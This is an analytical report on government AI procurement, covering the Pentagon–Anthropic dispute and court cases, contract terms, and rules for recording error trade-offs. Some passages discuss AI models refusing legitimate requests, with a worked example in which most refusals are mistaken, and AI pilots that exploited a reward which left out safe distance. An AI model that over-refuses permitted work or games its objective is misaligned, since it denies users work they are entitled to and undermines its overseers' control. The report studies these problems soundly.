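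A Pentagon strategy of January 9, 2026 called for "any lawful use" terms in all AI contracts and for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

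The government did more than end the contract. On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

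### Who should decide what is off limits

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had advised agencies to list disallowed outcomes, but here the buyer and the seller disagreed about whose list should apply.

The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit on its use of Claude. Its case rested largely on a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was concerned that Anthropic could change the model's safeguards and weights. He also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding and told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

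The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, argued from democratic accountability. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer said that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". His reasoning was, in effect, that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive.

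There is also a practical argument for the Pentagon's position, which is that vague contract terms are a particular problem when the supplier helps to interpret them. For example, whether Patriot's automatic mode counts as "lethal autonomous warfare" depends on the definition, and a battery commander facing an incoming missile can't wait for the Pentagon's and the supplier's lawyers to agree on one.

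Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that the government rejected any restrictions. The best general argument for such limits is that "lawful" can be a weak constraint on a new technology. Suppose the law lets an agency buy people's location records from a data broker. When analysts had to read the records themselves, they could follow only a few people. With a language model, the agency might profile millions, and a contract allowing "any lawful use" would permit it. The agency's own lawyers would also be the first to decide what was lawful, perhaps in secret.

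Under either argument, a company can decline to sell, as Thayer accepts, and the government can decline to buy, so neither side has to give way. If the Pentagon had simply let the contract end, the disagreement would have resembled many other failed negotiations. The legal dispute was about whether the government could also treat the company's refusal as a security threat.

### The two court cases

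Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | A 2018 law on supply-chain security, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's measures on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
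| Main ruling | Set the designation aside on August 27 | Upheld the designation, 2–1, on September 25 |

In California, Anthropic argued that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration, according to Metz. Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for the company, called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim".

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, viewed the risks differently from the start. In April it weighed possible financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military gets AI during an active conflict, and favoured the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the court's main ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

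The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He did not think the lack of a kill switch settled the question, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one for ever. He also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude. He agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

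The judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the other law, which defines a supply-chain risk more narrowly. The same conduct could therefore count as a risk under one law but not the other.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, "manipulate" covers only deliberate subversion and deceit, because the 2018 law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She didn't think Congress had meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary although Congress's own words pointed to other kinds of threat.

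Under the majority's reading, any vendor with a policy that the Pentagon considers an obstacle could present the same risk, because every developer changes how its model behaves from one version to the next. Under Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude itself, but it would have a harder time keeping Claude out of products that its contractors build, where the Pentagon is not a party to the sale of Claude.

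Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

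### What other vendors accept

Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy applied to AI contracts in general. A vendor that signs such a term gives up the right to ban any lawful use in its contract, which is the main difference from what Anthropic offered. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in a court brief.

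GSA considered similar terms for civilian contracts. It published its March draft on the day the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presents that dispute as background to the draft. The draft gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. GSA dropped both terms in June. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June licence covered only the purposes named in the contract and the features the vendor sells commercially. Will does not report that either term returned in October.

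A company selling to a civilian agency has to hand over its acceptable use policy, so OMB assumes that it has one, whereas a company selling to the Pentagon is supposed to omit such limits.

If an agency downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer can't retrain or withdraw that copy, which removes the risk that Michael described. But the agency has to find its own updates, and a developer that put limits in the licence would be unlikely to discover a breach.

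### Law, contract and training as constraints

A government or a vendor can try to rule out a use of AI in at least three ways, and none is a substitute for another.

| Constraint | Who sets it | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures and courts | Makes the use illegal with any product | Changes slowly, and officials are the first to interpret it |
| Contract | The vendor and the agency | Lets the vendor object, sue or stop supplying | Binds only those who signed, and the vendor has to learn of the breach |
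| Training | The developer | Makes the model likely to refuse | The model often lacks context and makes mistakes in both directions |

In the example of the agency that wants to profile millions of people from location records it bought legally, both the law and an "any lawful use" contract permit the project. Anthropic's contract would forbid it, but the model would still do the work unless its developer had trained it to refuse or had put a filter in front of it. Conversely, a model trained to refuse might do so even after the vendor had signed a contract permitting the project, and the agency would have paid for a use that the product didn't provide.

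GSA's March draft prohibited using the vendor's policies as grounds for the system to refuse requests, but it did not require the vendor to retrain the model or change its weights. Developers often implement their policies through training, so a vendor could have removed its filters, left the trained refusals in place, and argued that it had complied.

Trained refusals, like the penalties in an AI pilot's reward, also make a behaviour less likely without ruling it out. Suppose staff send a model 100,000 requests a month, 40 of them for a forbidden purpose, and the model refuses 90% of the forbidden requests and 0.5% of the legitimate ones. It would block 36 forbidden requests, let four through, and mistakenly refuse about 500 legitimate ones. About 93% of its refusals would be mistakes because legitimate requests far outnumber forbidden ones, just as so many of Patriot's engagements in 2003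 were against friendly aircraft because those far outnumbered enemy targets. Better training would lower both error rates, but a model given only one request may be unable to tell whether a judge has approved the surveillance or whether a person will make the final decision to fire.

Michael was worried about a company that both objected to the Pentagon's plans and controlled the next version of the model. A ban in a contract could not have disabled Claude, and a developer with no objections would have had little reason to train Claude to refuse. But the government depends on that same control for neutrality, since GSA's clause requires vendors to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" their models for accuracy.

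An agency that needs a firmer limit can build it outside the model. A model that isn't connected to a weapon's controls or to a database of Americans' movements can't fire the weapon or search the database, however it was trained. The agency could connect the model later, so the protection lasts only as long as its officials want it to. The same is true of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, because it is the department's own policy. Congress could forbid either of the disputed uses by statute. Contracts allowing "any lawful use" would then exclude that use for every vendor, so no company would need to ask for its own ban.

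## What officials are told to record about trade-offs, and what they do record

When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over Claude, both could point to a contract that named the two forbidden uses. Many choices in the earlier cases were much less well documented. Michigan's logic trees contained no estimate of the harm a false accusation does, and Amsterdam apparently never decided how large a gap between groups it would accept. In 2021 a US commission advised agencies to write such choices down. Several governments now require some record, but few of the requirements cover the harm errors cause, and buyers often record very little.

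### The commission's advice

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, which delivered its final report in March 2021. The commission's advice on trade-offs is in an appendix, also published as a paper by Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*. Eric Horvitz was the commissioner who led the commission's work on ethics. He and his colleagues wrote the paper for national security agencies but thought the advice applied more widely.

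They argue that choosing an operating threshold is a value judgement. In a medical system, for example, it affects how many patients get treatment too late and how many get a dangerous treatment they don't need. Better data and modelling can reduce both errors, so deciding how much to spend on them is a value judgement too. (One sentence in the paper warns that catching more real cases often raises "false negatives", where the authors must mean false positives.)

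Values also enter through the objective function. The weights matter, and so does the choice of which factors to include at all, as Boston found when its program gave no weight to disrupting families' schedules. Horvitz and colleagues advise agencies to:

- write down the thresholds and weights they choose, why they chose them, and what rates of false positives and false negatives they will accept;
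- work out which outcomes policy forbids, and build in limits that rule them out;
- keep the ability to change settings for a different context or policy;
- have suitable experts review the documents and the system's behaviour, more than once if needed;
- remember that performance figures are averages over many cases and change with the setting and the workload.

Horvitz and colleagues want each agency to have a stable list of disallowed outcomes that applies to all its systems, and a further list for each system. They compare this approach with the Pentagon's existing practice for system safety. They also want developers to record which definition of fairness they used, the alternatives, and the reasons for their choice. Amsterdam did much of this when it chose to equalise the false positive share.

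Their example of conflicting goals is a system that predicts when aircraft need maintenance. Its owner wants few false alarms, few missed faults, few extra sensors on the aircraft, precise advice about what to repair, and a system that adapts when the aircraft start flying different missions. Removing sensors, for instance, leaves less evidence for precise advice.

An invented example shows why they want agencies to revisit the settings. Suppose a fault in flight is 50 times as bad as a needless inspection. By the threshold formula used for the benefits agency, mechanics should inspect an aircraft when the chance of a fault exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. In a war, keeping a sound aircraft on the ground might do five times as much harm as in peacetime, which would raise the threshold to 5/55, or about 9%. An air force that kept the peacetime setting would ground many aircraft it needed. If the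 record gave only the 2% threshold and not the two harms used to calculate it, nobody could tell that the threshold was out of date.

Horvitz and colleagues also warn about objectives that leave out something people care about. They compare the results to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water, can't make it stop, and floods the house. The AI pilots that attacked head-on are a milder case: they were rewarded for winning the fight but not for keeping a safe distance. Writing down the objective helps only if a reader notices what is missing, which is one reason to have someone other than the designers review it.

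The advice has gaps too. Horvitz and colleagues recognise that "someone or some organization" has to decide, but their recommendations on trade-offs don't include naming the decision-maker. They also give no method for putting a value on an error, which is the hardest part of the job.

### What official rules require

The main US rule on buying AI is OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22. It applies to federal contracts put out for bids since the end of September 2025. It does not cover intelligence agencies, components of national security systems, or common commercial products such as a word processor with some AI features. It also does not bind states or cities, so it would not have applied to the buyers of MiDAS or ShotSpotter.

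OMB's rules are much stronger on testing than on trade-offs. Contracts must let the agency monitor the system regularly. An agency that runs an independent evaluation must choose its own data, which the vendor should not be able to see. Before offering a financial incentive, officials must consider whether its metric is correctly tied to the outcome they want. New York's formula for gunshot alerts would have been hard to justify under that rule. OMB also encourages agencies to make vendors correct behaviour "defined as unacceptable", and wants them to decide in advance, where practicable, what would lead them to stop using a system.

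But the memorandum does not instruct agencies to record the cost of a false positive, the weights in an objective function, or who chose either. An agency could comply fully and still leave the threshold at the supplier's default. Similarly, the neutrality rules that OMB added in December 2025 require vendors to supply documents but do not require anyone to set a pass mark.

A companion memorandum governs how agencies use AI. According to a summary by the law firm Hunton, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, agencies must assess the purpose, expected benefit, performance and continuing effects of each "high-impact" system. They must also publish any waivers and stop or pause any system that does not meet the minimum requirements. AI is high-impact when its output is the primary basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety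 or access to public services. An agency whose model only flags claims for review could argue that the model is not high-impact because the reviewer's judgement is the primary basis for the decision, much as Allegheny County says that its score supports professional judgement.

Canada's federal departments must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions. This questionnaire assigns each system one of four impact levels and asks officials to describe the trade-offs they considered between clients' interests and the programme's objectives. The trade-off question is close to the commission's advice, but an official can answer it in a sentence without giving a number.

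UK government departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The template has fields for the tool's purpose, the alternatives considered, the model's performance and the senior official responsible.

The EU's AI Act goes furthest on objectives. For a high-risk system, the developer's technical documentation has to cover "what the system is designed to optimise for", how much the different parameters matter, and any trade-offs made in meeting the Act's technical requirements. The developer writes this mainly for regulators, so a public buyer may never see it unless the contract uses the EU's model clauses for public buyers, which have the supplier hand it over. Even then, the documentation covers the developer's choices, so if a police force or benefits office later moves the threshold, the reason won't be in it.

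Defence buyers work under separate rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, focuses on responsibility and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers to answer for responsible AI. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) lists 20 documents that staff may need when they buy software through the Pentagon's standard route for software-heavy programmes, the Software Acquisition Pathway.

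| | Target | Error costs | Weights | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's advice | Intended use and measures of success | Acceptable error rates, with reasons | Yes | Expert review, but no name |
| US memorandum on buying AI | Metrics tied to the agency's mission | No | No | A team of officials, but no name |
| Canada's impact assessment | The need the system will meet | Trade-offs in words | No | Whether anyone is accountable |
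| UK transparency record | The tool's purpose | Performance, but no costs | No | Senior official responsible |
| EU AI Act documentation | What the system optimises | Accuracy and risks, but no costs | Importance of parameters | People who sign the test reports |
| Pentagon software pathway | Users' needs | Performance criteria, in separate guidance | No | Official who accepts the risk |

None of the six requires officials to put a figure on how bad an error would be. Officials can ask a supplier for accuracy and error rates, because those come from tests. To put a figure on an error, they would have to judge how much harm to accept and who should bear it, and they may be reluctant to make that judgement under their own names.

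### A trial run of the Pentagon's guidance

Lugo and Davis examined whether a Pentagon team following the official guidance would learn what to do about AI. They invented a program that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and took it through the planning stage on paper alongside an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each of five concerns, they rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent.

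| Concern | Rating for the targeting programme | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data and the rights to it | Partial | No minimum standard for labels, origins or versions of the data |
| Testing | Explicit | AI criteria are in supplementary guidance that staff may miss |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required link from each release to the data and model behind it |
| Upkeep after delivery | Partial | No set trigger for retraining or renewed approval |
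| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or review point |

The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, which relies on fixed logic and established data. So the gaps for the targeting programme come from its use of AI more than from weak guidance on software in general. Lugo and Davis found most of the relevant principles in the 20 documents, but the paperwork a programme team has to produce often had no place for them. They propose a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with required sections on training data and on what would trigger retraining, a return to an earlier version, or a new approval.

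A trigger of that kind might have helped with Patriot, whose classification criteria stayed the same when the Army took it from one war to another. But this was a study of documents, and one of the two authors made all the ratings. A real team might fill the gaps from experience or ignore guidance that looks explicit on paper. The rating for upkeep may also be too generous, because Lugo and Davis give credit for OMB's memorandum on buying AI. That memorandum doesn't apply to components of national security systems, so it almost certainly wouldn't cover a targeting programme.

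### A completed record for the benefits agency

The invented benefits agency from the start of this report must choose between a 9% threshold, based only on staff time, and a 33% threshold, based on both staff time and harm to claimants. It could record its choice on one page, with counts given per 10,000 claims.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Stop improper payments without holding up proper claims |
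| Decision the model informs | Whether a reviewer checks a claim before the agency pays it |
| Target variable | A past reviewer's ruling that a claim was improper |
| Known weakness | No rulings exist for claims that nobody reviewed, and past reviewers may have been harsher on some groups |
| Cost of a missed improper claim | $1,000 |
| Cost of a needless review | $100 in staff time, plus $400 for the claimant's wait. The $400 is a judgement made after talking to claimants' advisers. |
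| Weights | A dollar of harm to a claimant counts the same as a dollar of public money |
| Option 1: 9% threshold | 2,000 reviews, 1,400 of them needless, and 160 improper claims missed |
| Option 2: 33% threshold | 500 reviews, 200 of them needless, and 460 improper claims missed |
| Choice | 33% |
| What would change the choice | A claimant's wait that does less than $150 or more than $1,400 of harm |
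| Disallowed outcome | The agency refuses a claim or alleges fraud because of the score alone |
| Safeguard | The software cannot issue a refusal, and a reviewer must enter the evidence for one |
| Checks | The share of reviewed claims that are improper (60% expected), and a random sample of 50 claims that the model did not flag |
| Objection | The head of fraud control preferred 9%, because 33% lets through 300 more improper claims |
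| Decided by | The director of benefits, by name, on March 1, 2027 |
| Next review | September 1, 2027, or as soon as fewer than half of reviewed claims prove improper, or the supplier changes the model |

The figures of $150 and $1,400 come from the threshold formula. If *h* is the harm to a claimant from a needless review, the agency should review a claim when its probability of being improper is above

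(100 + *h*) / (1,100 + *h*)

The model in the example gives claims a probability of 2%, 20% or 60%. The formula gives 20% when *h* is $150 and 60% when *h* is $1,400. For any value in between, the agency should review only the 500 claims scored at 60%. The $400 estimate is the least certain number in the example, but the true harm could be half as large or three times as large without changing the decision. A rough estimate may therefore be enough for officials who refuse to put a price on a claimant's wait because they can't do it precisely.

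The record also lets critics dispute specific choices. A claimants' group could argue that past rulings are a poor target, and the head of fraud control could present evidence that a wait does only $50 of harm, which would make the 9% threshold cheaper.

Most of these entries have no effect unless the contract and the software reflect them. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to turn principles about human oversight into purchasing terms. It groups the requirements under five headings: explanation, human control, users' competence and workload, traceability, and how far the system may change over time. Each can become a mandatory requirement, a criterion for comparing bids, or a condition the system must meet before the buyer accepts it.

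The benefits agency might make it mandatory that reviewers can overrule any flag and that the software logs both the flag and the reviewer's decision. Abbasi and colleagues give a similar clause as an example. The agency could compare bids by how well each system's explanations help reviewers spot mistaken flags. Before accepting the system, it could have its own reviewers work through claims whose answers it already knows.

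Officials could also use the log to see whether the human check was working. At the 33% threshold, they would expect reviewers to clear about 40% of flagged claims. If reviewers cleared only 5%, the model might be better than expected, or the reviewers might have started to trust it without checking, as Patriot's crews did. Abbasi and colleagues derived their scheme from earlier research and have not yet tried it in a real purchase.

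### What agencies and cities write down

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration. It draws on 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025 and on interviews with the officials involved. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so the results don't show how common any problem is across the government.

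Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, said they had difficulty defining requirements and contract terms. One of the 13 purchases was Maven, a defence programme that uses AI to search images for possible targets. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined or documented requirements, because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials later found they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and began adding performance requirements to the follow-on contracts.

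In other cases, nobody had asked for the AI. The General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot as an extra. An agency in that position has no stated objective to judge the AI against.

Agencies also failed to record what they learned. The Department of Veterans Affairs tried SoKat, a system that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, and dropped it in January 2023 because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the cost. Officials recorded no lessons from the trial, although the department had several other AI purchases meant to prevent suicide. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency noticed that a model for assessing storm damage had trouble telling one type of dwelling from another. They told the vendor but kept no record of the problem, and the agency extended its use of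 that vendor for another year. The agency has since retired the model.

None of the four agencies required staff to collect such lessons systematically. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to start, and Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026. The auditors asked about lessons in general and did not check whether each purchase had a documented threshold or set of weights. Still, an agency that doesn't record why it abandoned a system probably doesn't record how heavily it weighed false positives.

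City governments have fewer specialists. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them from technology or innovation departments. The researchers recruited interviewees through personal contacts, and large cities were over-represented, so the average US city is probably less prepared than these seven.

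Three of the seven cities had set up an internal review for AI. Some had also adopted a standard vendor questionnaire about training data, test conditions and performance. But staff often didn't know how to judge the answers. One privacy specialist said her department needed someone with the expertise to say "what is acceptable here in terms of accuracy, error rates, thresholds". In another city, a team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk that it would give people false information.

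Guidance for these cities deliberately leaves the acceptable error rate to the buyer, which is reasonable because the right rate depends on local costs. But the buyers were hoping for a number. A worked example that starts from costs, as the benefits record does, would probably help them more than another list of questions for the vendor.

One city bought a gunshot-detection system from a vendor that supplied neither performance results nor advice on how to measure performance. Staff had to create their own metrics after the purchase. Those metrics could include false alarms, which New York's contract left out.

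### Whether a record changes the decision

A few purchases suggest that it can. Johnson and colleagues describe an IT director whose city required an AI review before any purchase. A vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". That answer was unacceptable under city policy, and she stopped the purchase. Another city tightened its rules for autonomous drones after the vendor disclosed where the drones were inaccurate. In Allegheny County, the developers wrote down what the model would gain and lose without race as a predictor, and recommended leaving race out.

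However, British police chiefs returned to a lower match threshold even though they had recorded that it was more biased, and outsiders could not challenge their reasoning at the time. None of these studies compares similar purchases with and without a written record. The closest to an experiment is the test in which language models wrote prediction code. The newer models did far better when the prompt described the decision the predictions were for. This is encouraging, but the test did not involve officials with budgets and deadlines.

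Sceptics can fairly say that most records will become a formality. Officials can fill in a form after they have made up their minds, and a long form may obscure the important choice. An Amsterdam councillor thought the city's many protocols had done this. In some of the cities, reviewers could criticise a purchase but not stop it, and purchases went ahead even when vendors had failed to meet the city's standards. The IT director's review worked because she could refuse to buy. A short record that an official must sign before the system goes live would probably influence decisions more than a long assessment that cannot block the system.

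Supplier secrecy limits only part of what a buyer can record. Vendors cited intellectual property when they refused to answer cities' questions, and several would not break down their accuracy by demographic group. A buyer may therefore be unable to record a model's target variable or weights. But it can still decide for itself how serious a needless review is, which outcomes to forbid and who will sign. It can also measure error rates by running the system on its own cases, if the contract allows this. If a vendor won't say what its model predicts, the buyer can record the refusal and decide whether to go ahead anyway.

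Another objection is that buyers often can't know their goals until they have tried something. Boston's parents could not judge the weights until they saw a timetable, and Hawley blamed fixed early requirements for some of Patriot's problems. Maven's managers might have waited years if they had tried to specify everything first. The official advice allows for this. Horvitz and colleagues recommend prototypes and expect agencies to revise their weights during development. OMB prefers contracts that state the desired outcome and leave the method open. Maven's officials reported giving several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger contracts.

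A record can allow for this if officials date it and replace it as they learn. The benefits agency could start with a guess of $400, run the model for three months without acting on its scores, and then revise the figure. The agency should fill in every line of the record before the model affects anyone's payments, because from then on the experiment can harm claimants.

The hardest problem is that many purchases never reach the stage where anyone would ask for a record. Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities most often get AI without a formal tender. Staff buy a cheap subscription on a government payment card, accept a free or donated tool, or join a contract another government has already signed. Vendors also add AI to software cities already use. Johnson and colleagues relied on interviews, not a count of purchases, but their conclusion fits GAO's example of the unrequested chatbot.

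Rules that exempt small purchases make sense for office furniture, where cheap products carry little risk, but a free transcription tool can expose residents' private information, and a cheap model can rank thousands of benefit claims. OMB suggests that agencies consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding AI features, which would help with software under contract but not with a tool that an employee signs up for on their own.

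Some cities take the better approach of reviewing products whatever they cost. In one, employees must ask the IT department for a review before they get any new software. In another, even donated products need a contract and a central review. A government could likewise require a record of trade-offs when staff first use a system to make or inform decisions about people, however they obtained it. Most uses of a transcription tool would need no record, but an employee who began using a free chatbot to sort benefit claims would have to fill one in.
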